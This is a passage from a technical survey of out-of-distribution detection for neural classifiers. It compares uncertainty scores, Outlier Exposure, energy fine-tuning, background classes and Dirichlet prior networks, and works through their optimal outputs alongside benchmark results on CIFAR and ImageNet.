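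The oracle did much better than the Mahalanobis score, and Li and colleagues traced much of the difference to irrelevant features. They ran principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, on familiar and OOD features together. When they kept only the number of directions that worked best, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score rose by more than ten points on average. But the best directions differed from one OOD dataset to another. For one network, the 32 directions that helped on ImageNet-OOD made detection significantly worse on Textures and on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs. So developers can't know which features to keep if they don't know what kind of outlier will arrive.

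Label ambiguity causes other errors. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, such as a desk with a keyboard and a mouse, and classifiers are much less certain about them. When Li and colleagues compared only these images with ImageNet-OOD, uncertainty scores reached an AUROC of about 60%. The networks made the opposite error on the striped patterns in Textures, where they were as confident as on familiar photographs. Across 14 networks and three OOD datasets, the maximum softmax probability averaged an FPR95 of 66.5%, so about two-thirds of the OOD images passed as familiar. For a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, FPR95 was at least 95% on sentences drawn from image captions.

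### Proposed repairs

Li and colleagues go through the usual remedies and reject each as a general solution.

- **Ensembles and Bayesian methods.** Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as training data grow. With unlimited familiar data it would vanish, yet OOD inputs would still exist. Li and colleagues trained a final layer to separate airplanes, dogs and trucks from fixed features, and estimated the uncertainty in its weights. As they added training data, detection got worse and approached that of a single ordinary model.
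- **Scale.** Across 54 networks, more accurate ones generally detected OOD inputs better. However, the largest one tested in detail, a vision model pretrained on internet-scale data, still left the oracle more than five points short of perfect on ImageNet-OOD. Available scores did worse than the oracle.
- **Outlier Exposure.** This training improved detection of most new classes, but not of handwritten digits, which look unlike the natural photographs used as outliers. It also lowered accuracy by more than 10% on altered or differently sourced images of known classes.
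- **An added "unseen" class.** They trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unseen class. It put bottles and cans in the unseen class, as intended, but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than cups.
- **Combining scores.** Adding the softmax and Mahalanobis scores helped some networks on Textures, but gave no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD.

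The argument about ensembles assumes that enough familiar data would settle a network's output everywhere. That holds for a simple final layer on fixed features, which is what Li and colleagues tested, and for a straight-line classifier on the example line. It need not hold for a flexible network, because familiar data constrain its output only where familiar inputs occur. Several such networks could agree perfectly on the training distribution and still disagree elsewhere. This disagreement isn't guaranteed, but the gains from ensembles on ImageNet suggest that it often occurs.

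Paplhám and colleagues nonetheless accept the broader point, noting that a classifier's epistemic uncertainty vanishes with enough data while the density ratio does not.

Li and colleagues conclude that detectors should estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. A discriminator does this for the kinds of outliers it was trained on, but their experiment with cups and skyscrapers shows why that isn't enough reason to prefer discriminators. Like earlier critics, they doubt that developers can usually collect representative outliers, and they give driving as an example of a task where each unexpected situation is different.

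They also reject modelling the familiar data alone. Suppose familiar inputs are normally distributed around 0 and OOD inputs around 2, both with unit variance. A density model centred on 0 describes the familiar data perfectly, yet it rates an OOD input at 0.5 as more familiar than a familiar input at −1. If the model's centre is moved far to the left, it describes the data badly but becomes the best possible detector, because it then rates inputs further left as more familiar.

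### The case for using them anyway

The most practical reply is that these scores need no examples of outliers. Van Amersfoort and colleagues point out that anyone who had the actual OOD data could trivially train a binary classifier, but that this data isn't available. For example, no one can collect scans of a disease that has not yet appeared on any scan. The researchers also used no outliers when they chose the strength of DUQ's penalty for CIFAR-10. They picked the value that best separated the network's correct answers from its mistakes on familiar images, and found that it also worked well for detecting outliers.

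Another reply is that label ambiguity matters to anyone who relies on the labels. At 0 on the line, the classifier is wrong half the time, so flagging that point is sensible when the aim is to avoid wrong answers, even though it is a mistake when the aim is to find strange inputs. Paplhám and colleagues point out that the best score changes when detection is part of the classifier's task, as in selective classification, where a system may decline to answer.

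*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) measured both abilities in 56 versions of one ImageNet network, each trained differently. The table gives AUROC for three of the paper's 21 scores. KNN is the distance from an input's features to those of nearby training examples, and GRAM compares statistics of the features at several layers.

| Score | Correct answers vs mistakes, familiar images | Correctly classified familiar images vs OOD | Misclassified familiar images vs OOD |
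|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 84.8% | 90.7% | 67.7% |
| KNN | 63.2% | 89.1% | 84.0% |
| GRAM | 50.0% | 89.7% | 89.7% |

The softmax score is good at catching mistakes, and for the same reason it often confuses a misclassified familiar image with an OOD one. GRAM avoids this confusion but gives no warning of ordinary mistakes. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also found that softmax-based scores caught mistakes best in both network designs they tested. A system that collects strange inputs to define new classes needs to distinguish them from mistakes, but one that sends every doubtful case to the same human reviewer may not.

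The scores also work well on many benchmarks, so a conceptual mismatch does not always produce large errors. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) compared detectors that use no outliers with a linear classifier trained on labelled examples of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and SVHN as the unfamiliar data, the gap in AUROC was 0.1 points. It was between 2 and 10 points in most near OOD tests and reached 29 points on newsgroup posts about Mac hardware. These gaps only roughly measure what labels add, because the labelled classifier and the best detectors often used different features. In one test, both used the same features from a CIFAR-100 network, with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, and the labelled classifier reached 95.3% while the best detector reached 63.5%.

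Balachandran earlier reported that the gap grows as OOD data become more similar to the training data, but retracted this claim after finding that the similarity measure was itself a detection score. The correlation almost disappeared when it was recomputed with an independent measure.

Some apparent failures come from flaws in the test. Balachandran first measured an AUROC of 32.6% for a detector on scanned documents, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The network had trained on memos, the class that was supposed to be unfamiliar. After removing memos from the training data and retraining the network, Balachandran measured 91.1%.

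Researchers who study epistemic uncertainty have responded differently to Li and colleagues. *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) agrees with them and rejects OOD detection as a test of epistemic uncertainty, but still reports OOD results for interested readers. *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) acknowledges the objection but keeps the test because it revealed differences between methods that other tests barely showed. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) also cites the objection but still reports OOD results.

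### Stability across datasets and networks

Krumpl and colleagues tested their 21 scores on eight OOD datasets and found that none was best on all of them, which limits the usefulness of good average results. The type of OOD data accounted for 34% of the variation in AUROC, and the pairing of score and network for another 21%, much more than either the score or the network alone. Several scores did best on the network trained with the standard recipe, on which researchers had probably developed them. Scores based on distances or feature statistics, such as KNN and GRAM, were more consistent across networks.

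More accurate classifiers were not reliably better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. On average, AUROC rose with accuracy up to 76%, the level reached with the standard training recipe. It then declined slightly in networks trained with more elaborate recipes to higher accuracy.

Which score works best also depends on the network's design. In Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's convolutional networks, the energy score and the largest logit were among the best on near OOD data, while scores based on distances and class boundaries led on more distant data. In their vision transformers, the leading scores used gradients or measured how well a few main directions could reconstruct the features. Monte Carlo dropout helped more with many classes than with ten.

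Choosing a score by testing several on sample outliers does not fully solve the problem. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) notes that theory offers no general guarantee that a rule fitted to one kind of OOD data will work on another. Dependence on sample outliers limits a discriminator in the same way, although choosing among a few scores leaves less room to overfit than training a whole network.

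Sometimes the features contain too little information for either approach. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors in 264 settings, on networks that predict material properties. Every detector that used no outliers had a median AUROC within one point of guessing. Classifiers trained on labelled examples of the OOD data averaged only 54%.

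## Training a classifier's uncertainty on example outliers

The uncertainty scores in the previous section came from classifiers trained only on familiar inputs. Developers who have training outliers can also use them to train the classifier itself to be less certain on unfamiliar inputs. Several methods do this, and in theory most of them make the classifier learn the same probability that a discriminator learns, even though the methods look quite different.

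### The confidence loss and Outlier Exposure

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, proposed the confidence loss, which adds a term for outliers to a classifier's usual loss. Let f_y(x) be the probability that the classifier gives class y. For a familiar example with label y, the loss is −log f_y(x), as in ordinary training. For an outlier, it is an adjustable weight times

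−(1/K) Σ log f_y(x) − log K,

where K is the number of known classes. This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between the uniform distribution and the classifier's output. It is 0 if every class gets 1/K and grows as the output becomes more confident. With ten classes, an output of 91% for one class and 1% for each of the others costs 1.85.

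Lee and colleagues noted that the added term might harm classification, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 and SVHN rose slightly. They considered it infeasible to sample every type of outlier, so they trained a second network to generate artificial ones near the edge of the familiar data.

Outlier Exposure uses the same loss with real outliers from large, varied collections. Hendrycks and colleagues used photographs from the web for the CIFAR classifiers and Wikipedia sentences for text classifiers. They usually fine-tuned an already trained classifier, with a weight of 0.5 on the outlier term for images and 1 for text. The detector still uses the maximum softmax probability. Average AUROC over several kinds of test outliers not used in training rose from 89.3% to 97.8% for CIFAR-10, from 73.1% to 87.9% for CIFAR-100 and from 82.7% to 97.7% for newsgroup posts.

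The same idea works for models that aren't classifiers. PixelCNN++, the density model that assigned higher density to house numbers than to CIFAR-10 photographs, had an AUROC of only 15.8% on SVHN in these experiments. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned it with a penalty that applied unless an outlier's log density was at least a set margin below a familiar image's. This raised the AUROC to 75.8%, still far below the 98.4% of a classifier with Outlier Exposure.

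### The best possible output

Bitterwolf and colleagues derived the output that minimizes the confidence loss. Suppose, as for the discriminator, that the network can give each input any output. Let p(in|x) again be the share of familiar examples among all training examples near x, and let p(y|x, in) be the share of those familiar examples that belong to class y. Apart from a constant, the part of the loss that comes from x is

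−p(in|x) Σ p(y|x, in) log f_y − (1 − p(in|x)) Σ (1/K) log f_y.

Both sums contain the same logarithms, so they combine into −Σ t_y log f_y, where

t_y = p(in|x) p(y|x, in) + (1 − p(in|x))/K.

The numbers t_y add up to 1 and are never negative, so they form a probability distribution. The combined loss equals the entropy of t, which training cannot change, plus the KL divergence between t and f, which is zero only if f equals t. The best output is therefore

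f_y(x) = p(in|x) p(y|x, in) + (1 − p(in|x))/K.

This is a mixture of the ideal classifier's output and the uniform distribution, in proportions set by the ideal discriminator's output. For example, if p(in|x) is 60% and the class is certain, a ten-class classifier gives that class 64% and each of the others 4%. A classifier trained this way has to learn what a discriminator would learn, even though it has no separate output for whether an input is in-distribution.

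Both terms of the loss are averages, so the weight on the outlier term has the same role as the ratio of outliers to familiar examples in p(in|x). A weight of 0.5 has the same effect as one outlier for every two familiar examples.

### Extra outputs for outliers

A more direct way to include outliers is to give them their own background class. Thulasidasan, Thapa and colleagues (2021) did this in *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift*, using a large, uncurated collection of outliers. They describe the resulting classifier as a discriminator, and its optimal outputs support that description. The best output for each class is the share of nearby training examples with that label, so a known class y gets p(in|x) p(y|x, in) and the background class gets 1 − p(in|x).

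Thulasidasan and colleagues proposed this method as a baseline for later work. Hendrycks and colleagues had earlier tested a similar option, a "reject" class. Even when they trained it with outliers, it detected unfamiliar inputs less well than an ordinary classifier trained with Outlier Exposure.

Bitterwolf and colleagues also train a classifier and a discriminator together. Their network has one output for each of the K known classes and one more for the discriminator. The network converts this extra output to a probability separately from the others, so raising it doesn't lower the probabilities of the known classes, as it would with a background class. The two tasks affect each other only through the layers they share.

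An extra output can also start without outliers. DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, gave a classifier a second output, c, between 0 and 1. During training, they replaced the predicted probability p of the correct class with

c · p + (1 − c),

so a low c acts as a hint that moves the prediction toward the right answer. Each hint costs an adjustable weight times −log c. If p is 20%, lowering c from 1 to 0.5 raises the adjusted probability to 60% and cuts the classification loss from 1.61 to 0.51, at a cost of 0.69 times the weight. The network can therefore reduce its total loss by giving a low c to examples that it would otherwise get wrong.

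In a toy dataset with two noisy classes, the classifier's extra output, c, was low where the classes overlapped, so it responded to label ambiguity. Hendrycks and colleagues added a training term that lowers c on example outliers, which makes it more like an in-versus-out classifier. On CIFAR-10, average AUROC was 84.4% for the maximum softmax probability, 86.9% for c, and 93.7% for c trained with outliers. On Tiny ImageNet, c did slightly worse than the softmax probability without outliers (63.4% versus 65.3%) but reached 90.6% with them.

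### Energy fine-tuning

The energy score, log Σ exp(z_c), depends on the overall level of the logits, which ordinary training leaves free. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, used outliers to train this level. Let S(x) be the energy score, with higher values for more familiar inputs, and choose an upper target u and a lower target l. Energy fine-tuning adds two penalties to the classification loss:

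- (u − S(x))² for a familiar example whose score is below u
- (S(x) − l)² for an outlier whose score is above l

The loss does not penalize familiar examples that score above u or outliers that score below l. Liu and colleagues first tried a single penalty on the difference between familiar and outlier scores, but the scores drifted during training, so they set a separate target for each group.

Between the targets, the expected penalty at x is p(in|x)(u − S)² + (1 − p(in|x))(S − l)². Its slope is zero at

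S = p(in|x) · u + (1 − p(in|x)) · l.

The best score is an average of the two targets, weighted by the ideal discriminator's output, p(in|x). With targets of 23 and 5, an input that is 90% likely to be familiar scores 21.2, and one that is 30% likely scores 10.4. The score rises whenever p(in|x) rises, so it ranks inputs exactly as the discriminator does.

Bitterwolf and colleagues, who proved this, also showed that the new penalties need not conflict with classification, because adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities. The best class probabilities are therefore still p(y|x, in), without the uniform distribution that Outlier Exposure mixes in.

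Liu and colleagues found that energy fine-tuning clearly outperformed Outlier Exposure with the same outliers, reducing average FPR95 from 8.5% to 3.3% for CIFAR-10 and from 58.1% to 47.6% for CIFAR-100. Later comparisons did not reproduce this advantage. Bitterwolf and colleagues found energy fine-tuning slightly worse. Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured an FPR95 of 18.2% for energy fine-tuning and 13.8% for Outlier Exposure on CIFAR-10, and 66.9% and 61.9% on ImageNet. Both later groups used different training outliers from Liu and colleagues, so neither method seems to be better in general.

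### Three scores

Bitterwolf and colleagues reduced these methods to three scores. Let m(x) be the highest of the class probabilities p(y|x, in), meaning the ideal classifier's top probability on the assumption that the input is familiar. The scores are

- s1 = p(in|x)
- s2 = p(in|x) · m(x)
- s3 = p(in|x) · (m(x) − 1/K) + 1/K

| Method | Score read from the network | Best possible score |
|---|---|---|
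| Discriminator | Its output | s1 |
| Background class | 1 minus the background probability | s1 |
| Background class | Probability of the top known class | s2 |
| Energy fine-tuning | Energy score | Same ranking as s1 |
| Outlier Exposure | Maximum softmax probability | s3 |

A network with both a classifier and a discriminator can produce any of the three, because developers can choose how to multiply its outputs. A network with a background class can also produce s3 if developers divide the background probability evenly among the known classes.

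The three scores can rank the same inputs differently. Suppose there are ten classes and two inputs. Input A is probably familiar, but its class is unclear. Input B is probably an outlier, but it strongly resembles one known class.

| Input | Probability of being in-distribution (s1) | Top class probability | s2 | s3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.270 | 0.280 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.285 | 0.355 |

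A discriminator scores A as far more familiar than B. When that score is multiplied by the top class probability, B scores slightly higher than A, and with Outlier Exposure B scores clearly higher. If the outliers encountered in use match those in training, s1 gives the right order, because B has a 70% chance of being an outlier.

The final + 1/K in s3 doesn't affect the ranking. s3 can rank inputs differently from s2 because it subtracts 1/K from the top class probability before multiplying, which gives the classifier's confidence more influence. B's top class probability is 3.2 times A's, and the subtraction raises that ratio to 4.3. With 1,000 classes, 1/K is 0.001 and the two scores are almost the same.

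Unlike a discriminator's ranking, the rankings by s2 and s3 can change with the ratio of outliers to familiar examples in training. If training had used two outliers per familiar example instead of one, p(in|x) would be 82% for A and 18% for B. Their s3 scores would be 0.264 and 0.250, which puts A ahead again. The weight on the outlier term in Outlier Exposure therefore affects which inputs the detector flags in ways that moving the threshold cannot undo.

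A system with a background class could also skip the threshold and choose the highest of its eleven outputs. For A, the top known class gets 27% and the background class 10%, so the system gives A a label. For B, the background class gets 70%, so the system flags it. Label ambiguity affects this rule too. If A's chance of being familiar were 70%, its top known class would get 21% and the background class 30%, so the system would flag an input that is probably familiar.

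### When ambiguity looks like unfamiliarity

The one-euro coin classifier is the extreme case. For the side of the coin that is the same in every country, p(in|x) is 1 and the top class probability is 1/K. For a poker chip, p(in|x) is 0. With 20 countries, the scores are:

| Photograph | s1 | s2 | s3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared side of a coin | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Poker chip | 0% | 0% | 5% |

Longer training wouldn't help Outlier Exposure separate the shared side of a coin from a poker chip. In the thought experiment, half of each country's training photographs show the shared side. If those photographs are identical for every country, their average loss equals the loss on a poker chip with the same output. Training then moves both outputs toward the uniform distribution and doesn't teach the network to distinguish them. A background class avoids the problem because it gives coins and chips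 different labels.

The same thing happens at the point 0 in the example on a line. Here are the scores when the training outliers are uniform on [−15, 15], which was the case that a discriminator handled correctly:

| Test point | Right decision | s1 | s2 | s3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | accept | 62% | 31% | 50% |
| +8 | flag | below 0.01% | below 0.01% | 50% |
| −10 | flag | below 0.01% | below 0.01% | 50% |

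With only two classes, Outlier Exposure gives 0, +8 and −10 the lowest possible score. This corrects the ordinary classifier's near-certainty at +8 and −10. The centre of class B now scores 93%, so the detector can tell typical familiar inputs from outliers, but it can't accept 0 without accepting the outliers too. If all the training outliers are around +8, all three scores are close to 100% at −10, so the classifier misses outliers there, as the discriminator does.

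Most ambiguity is milder than in these examples. If a familiar photograph could equally well show a cat or a dog, its top class probability is 50%. In a ten-class problem, its s3 is then about 0.50, well above the 0.10 of an input that is certainly an outlier. But it still ranks below an input that has a clear class and only a 50% chance of being familiar, whose s3 is 0.55.

Mixing in the classifier's confidence can also help when the outliers met in use are unlike those in training. In that case p(in|x) may be a poor guide, and a low class probability can catch inputs that the discriminator misses. The score s2 is high only if both p(in|x) and the class probability are high, and it still separates the coin from the chip, although by only five percentage points. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend s2 as the safest choice when developers don't know what to expect, and they leave open whether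 s3 is ever fundamentally better.

### Dirichlet prior networks

Another solution to the coin problem is to change what the classifier outputs. An ordinary classifier outputs one list of class probabilities. A Dirichlet prior network, which Malinin and Gales (2018) introduced in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, outputs a probability distribution over such lists. It can therefore distinguish confidence that the classes are equally likely from a lack of any basis for choosing among them.

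The Dirichlet distribution has one positive number per class, α_c, called a concentration. The sum of the concentrations, α_0, is the precision. The average probability of class c is α_c/α_0, and the higher the precision, the closer the lists of class probabilities stay to that average. With three classes, concentrations of (34, 34, 34) produce lists in which each class gets roughly a third, while concentrations of (1, 1, 1) make every possible list equally likely. Both have the same average, so a detector that uses only the average can't distinguish them.

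Each list drawn from the distribution is like the output of one network in an ensemble, so *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2018) uses mutual information in the same way as for an ensemble. The mutual information is 0.01 for (34, 34, 34) and 0.27 for (1, 1, 1). *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (2019), also by Malinin and Gales, describes a prior network as emulating an ensemble, except that a formula gives the uncertainty directly, without sampling.

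An ordinary network already produces suitable values of α_c if α_c is set to exp(z_c). The average probabilities are then the usual softmax output, and the logarithm of the precision is the energy score. But multiplying every α_c by the same number changes the precision without changing the average probabilities. Malinin and Gales point out that standard cross-entropy therefore does not train the precision, so they needed a different loss.

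In the 2019 version, each training example has a target Dirichlet distribution. For a familiar example, the target concentration is β + 1 for the correct class and 1 for the others, where β is a large number that the developers choose. For an outlier, it is 1 for every class. The loss is the KL divergence between the network's distribution and the target. The same kind of calculation as for the confidence loss gives the best output:

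α_y = 1 + β p(in|x) p(y|x, in).

Summing the concentrations over the classes gives a precision of K + β p(in|x), which depends on the discriminator's probability and not on label ambiguity. With β = 100 and ten classes, input A has a precision of 100 and input B has 40, so they rank in the same order as under s1. For the coin classifier with 20 countries, the shared side has a concentration of 6 for each country and therefore a precision of 120, while a poker chip has a concentration of 1 for each country and a precision of 20.

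Nandy and colleagues found that trained networks do not separate the two causes of uncertainty so cleanly. One reason is that mutual information depends on the average as well as the precision. In their example with 100 classes, mutual information is 0.02 for a confident prediction, 0.23 for a prediction spread evenly over every class, and 0.42 for a completely flat distribution, which is the target for outliers. An ambiguous familiar input can therefore score closer to an outlier than to a confident prediction. Using the precision instead should avoid this, but in their experiments it also tended to be lower on familiar images that the network misclassified.

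Their remedy is to move the outliers further away by adding a term to the confidence loss. The term is proportional to the average of sigmoid(z_c) over the classes, where the sigmoid function maps each logit z_c to a number between 0 and 1. It rewards high logits for familiar examples and low logits for outliers. Because the sigmoid has an upper limit, the reward can't grow until it outweighs the classification loss, as it could if the term used the precision itself.

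Logits around −5 give concentrations of about 0.007. When all the concentrations are far below 1, each list puts nearly all its probability on one class, but the class changes from one list to the next, as in an ensemble whose networks predict different classes with high confidence. Nandy and colleagues compare three outputs with the same average. An ambiguous familiar input with concentrations of (10, 10, 10) has a mutual information of 0.03. For an outlier, concentrations of (3, 3, 3), which an earlier kind of loss might produce, give a mutual information of 0.10, while (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) gives 0.84, much easier to separate from the familiar input's 0.03. In effect, the method combines Outlier Exposure with training of the overall logit level, as energy fine-tuning does.

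### Real networks and the optimum

These equivalences hold only at the optimum, which real networks may not reach. In experiments by Bitterwolf and colleagues, energy fine-tuning, the background class and the jointly trained discriminator all had the same ideal score, s1, but on CIFAR-100 images, which none of them was trained on, their FPR95 was 66%, 72% and 78% respectively.

One reason is that a network may be unable to produce the best output. On the line with uniform outliers, the ideal output for class B after Outlier Exposure is 93% at +2 and falls back to 50% by +8. If the classifier's log-odds must be linear in x, as they are in the ordinary ideal classifier, its confidence can only grow with distance from the boundary. Training on outliers could make it less confident everywhere, but it would still be more confident at +8 than at +2.

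Limited data have a similar effect on flexible networks. Lee and colleagues trained a small network on two classes of points in a plane, with 100 outliers scattered over a large square around them. The network remained overconfident in areas near the familiar points where few outliers had fallen. With 100 outliers from a smaller square, it was confident only where the familiar points were. They expected enough outliers from the large square to give much the same result, but the number needed might be almost infinite in a space with many dimensions.

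Like the discriminator's formula, the formulas for s1, s2 and s3 do not determine a score where the training data contain neither familiar inputs nor outliers, so two methods with the same ideal score may score a new kind of outlier differently.

### Recent losses that use features

Shen and colleagues divide research on Outlier Exposure into work on better outliers and work on better losses. The early losses act on the network's logits or probabilities, while several recent ones act on its features. RecOE, the method Shen and colleagues propose, learns two subspaces of the feature space, each a small set of directions in which features can vary. One subspace should describe familiar inputs well, and the other should describe the training outliers.

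The method measures how well an input fits a subspace by its reconstruction error. It projects the input's features onto the subspace, which keeps only their variation along the subspace's directions, and computes the squared distance between the projection and the original features. Training lowers the errors of familiar inputs and outliers in their own subspaces, penalizes errors that are too small in the other subspace, and discourages the two subspaces from sharing directions. The detection score is the error in the outlier subspace minus the error in the familiar one. Like a discriminator's density ratio, the score compares how well the same input fits two sources.

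RecOE's average FPR95 was 4.4% on CIFAR-10 and 36.3% on ImageNet, compared with 13.8% and 61.9% for Outlier Exposure. Both methods used the same training outliers, so the improvement comes from the loss and the new score. When Shen and colleagues removed the penalty that separates the subspaces, FPR95 on CIFAR-10 rose to 29.2%, worse than ordinary Outlier Exposure. On ImageNet, a version with only the familiar subspace had an FPR95 of 38.2%, so comparing the two subspaces contributed less than the rest of the method.

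The advantage was less clear in a harder test. Shen and colleagues used 100 ImageNet classes as the familiar data and 800 others as the training outliers, then tested on other collections of photographs. RecOE lowered FPR95, the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar ones, from 69.2% to 63.6%. But AUROC, which measures performance over all thresholds, worsened from 85.8% to 80.8%.

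On the full ImageNet task, Mahalanobis++, a newer version of the Mahalanobis score, was one of the strongest competitors even though it used no outliers. Its FPR95 on the original network was 49.5%, well below the 61.9% that Outlier Exposure reached after fine-tuning. It also beat RecOE on far OOD data (27.9% compared with 31.5%), but RecOE was much better on near OOD data (41.2% compared with 71.2%).

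In another experiment, Shen and colleagues trained only the two subspaces and left the original network unchanged. This gave an FPR95 of 46.8%, less than three points better than Mahalanobis++ on the same network. Most of RecOE's advantage over Mahalanobis++ appeared only when training on the outliers also changed the features.

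## Comparisons on images with the same training outliers

In theory, a discriminator and a classifier trained on outliers learn much the same thing. Two studies tested this on small photographs by training both models on the same outliers. Nandy and colleagues published a short comparison in an appendix in 2020, and Bitterwolf and colleagues published a much larger one in 2022.

### CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as each other's outliers

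Label ambiguity doesn't affect a discriminator, and Nandy and colleagues acknowledged that using one was an obvious solution to their problem. But they doubted that it would recognize unseen outliers, and they compared it with their own version of the Dirichlet prior network.

The familiar data were the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs, and the training outliers were the 50,000 from CIFAR-100. The two datasets then swapped roles. The test outliers came from Tiny ImageNet, STL-10, Textures and the scene collections LSUN and Places365, all resized to 32 by 32 pixels. The table gives the average AUROC over three training runs. The figures for the ordinary classifier and Outlier Exposure come from the same paper and use the maximum softmax probability.

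| Familiar data | Test outliers | Ordinary classifier | Outlier Exposure | Dirichlet network | Discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 88.9% | 98.2% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | 75.9% | 81.4% | 85.3% | 93.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 90.3% | 98.4% | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Places365 | 89.4% | 98.1% | 98.9% | 98.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Textures | 88.8% | 99.4% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
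| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 68.8% | 89.5% | 94.5% | 84.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | STL-10 | 69.6% | 91.2% | 96.8% | 90.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 72.5% | 92.2% | 96.5% | 91.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Places365 | 70.7% | 89.3% | 94.5% | 88.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Textures | 62.8% | 79.7% | 85.2% | 65.4% |

With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the discriminator was within half a point of the Dirichlet network on four test sets and more than eight points better on STL-10. It also beat Outlier Exposure on all five. After the swap, it scored 5 to 20 points lower than the Dirichlet network on every test set. Nandy and colleagues concluded that a discriminator may be unsuitable in practice, because developers don't know what the outliers will be like.

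The argument relies on the two tasks being the same binary problem with the labels exchanged. If a discriminator classifies a Tiny ImageNet photograph as CIFAR-100, it correctly flags the photograph when CIFAR-10 is familiar, but the discriminator for the reverse task should wrongly accept it when CIFAR-100 is familiar. The results only partly fit this, since the AUROC on Tiny ImageNet was 99.0% in one task and still 84.8% in the other.

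AUROC can be high both when CIFAR-10 is the familiar data and when CIFAR-100 is, if the Tiny ImageNet photographs score between the two. Suppose the estimated probability of coming from CIFAR-10 is 98% for CIFAR-10 photographs, 3% for CIFAR-100 photographs and 20% for Tiny ImageNet photographs. The Tiny ImageNet photographs then rank as less familiar than the familiar data in both tasks. However, their estimated probability of coming from CIFAR-100 is 80%, so a system with a 50% threshold would accept them all as familiar in the second task. AUROC doesn't show this problem because it depends only on the ranking.

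The results on the two tasks probably differ because CIFAR-10 covers only ten classes. A network can learn to separate the datasets by recognizing those ten and assigning everything else to CIFAR-100. This rule works well when CIFAR-10 is the familiar dataset but poorly when CIFAR-100 is, because a striped surface, for example, belongs to none of the ten classes and so counts as familiar. That would explain the AUROC of 65.4% on Textures.

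The second task is therefore partly a test of narrow outliers. But Outlier Exposure used the same outliers and reached 79.7% on Textures, so they seem to reduce the discriminator's performance more. The discriminator also did worse on Textures than two methods that used no outliers, the mutual information of an ensemble of three networks (69.0%) and an evidential network (78.1%). It was 4.7 points behind Outlier Exposure on Tiny ImageNet and about a point or less behind on the remaining three test sets, a gap comparable to the variation between runs. On these four test sets, it was 16 to 21 points better than the ordinary classifier.

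The comparison may also favour the Dirichlet network, because Nandy and colleagues chose the best of its several uncertainty measures for each test set, while the discriminator had only one score. This made almost no difference, since using mutual information throughout would change only one of the ten figures, from 99.7% to 99.5%. Even with the maximum softmax probability, the Dirichlet network would still beat the discriminator on every test set in the second task.

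The discriminator clearly won only on STL-10, and that result is harder to interpret because most STL-10 classes, such as airplane, cat and truck, are also CIFAR-10 classes. A CIFAR-10 classifier therefore has a suitable label for most of the photographs. If the discriminator flags them, it is probably responding to how they look, perhaps because they were shrunk from a larger size. Whether that is useful depends on what the detector is for. If the goal is to keep every image the classifier can label, an AUROC of 93.7% here would mostly mean false alarms. The overlap may also explain why STL-10 was the easiest test set for the Dirichlet network in the second task, where the network's training outliers showed nearly the same things as STL-10.

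### OpenImages as training outliers

Bitterwolf and colleagues used much more varied outliers, nearly nine million photographs from the OpenImages collection, which they shrank to 32 by 32 pixels. Many earlier studies had used the 80 Million Tiny Images collection, but its creators withdrew it after critics found offensive pictures in it. The discriminators and the classifier with Outlier Exposure had the same network design and training schedule, with two outliers for every familiar image in each training step, so differences in the results are more likely to come from the loss.

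They used CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and tested on seven kinds of images that they had not used for training or tuning: CIFAR-100, 80 Million Tiny Images, SVHN, photographs of classrooms, photographs of celebrities' faces, and two kinds of artificial noise. The table gives FPR95 (lower is better). The combined score, s3, is calculated from the outputs of the discriminator and the classifier.

| Detector | Mean of all seven | CIFAR-100 | 80 Million Tiny Images | Mean of the other five |
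|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 53.0% | 60.4% | 53.4% | 51.4% |
| Discriminator, separate network | 23.5% | 83.8% | 65.8% | 3.0% |
| Discriminator, network shared with a classifier | 19.6% | 77.5% | 53.9% | 1.1% |
| Combined score, shared network | 16.1% | 58.7% | 42.9% | 2.2% |
| Outlier Exposure | 15.2% | 54.1% | 42.3% | 2.0% |

The separate discriminator was more than twice as good as the ordinary classifier on average across all seven test sets. However, it was much worse on CIFAR-100, where it accepted 83.8% of the images, compared with the 95% that a detector would accept by guessing.

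The average doesn't show this because most of the test sets were easy. At this threshold, every detector in the table that used outliers rejected all the classroom photographs and all the noise, so three of the seven numbers in its average are zero. The ordinary classifier had accepted half of the classrooms and two-thirds of one kind of noise, so the discriminator's improvements on these sets, SVHN and the faces outweighed its losses on the two difficult sets.

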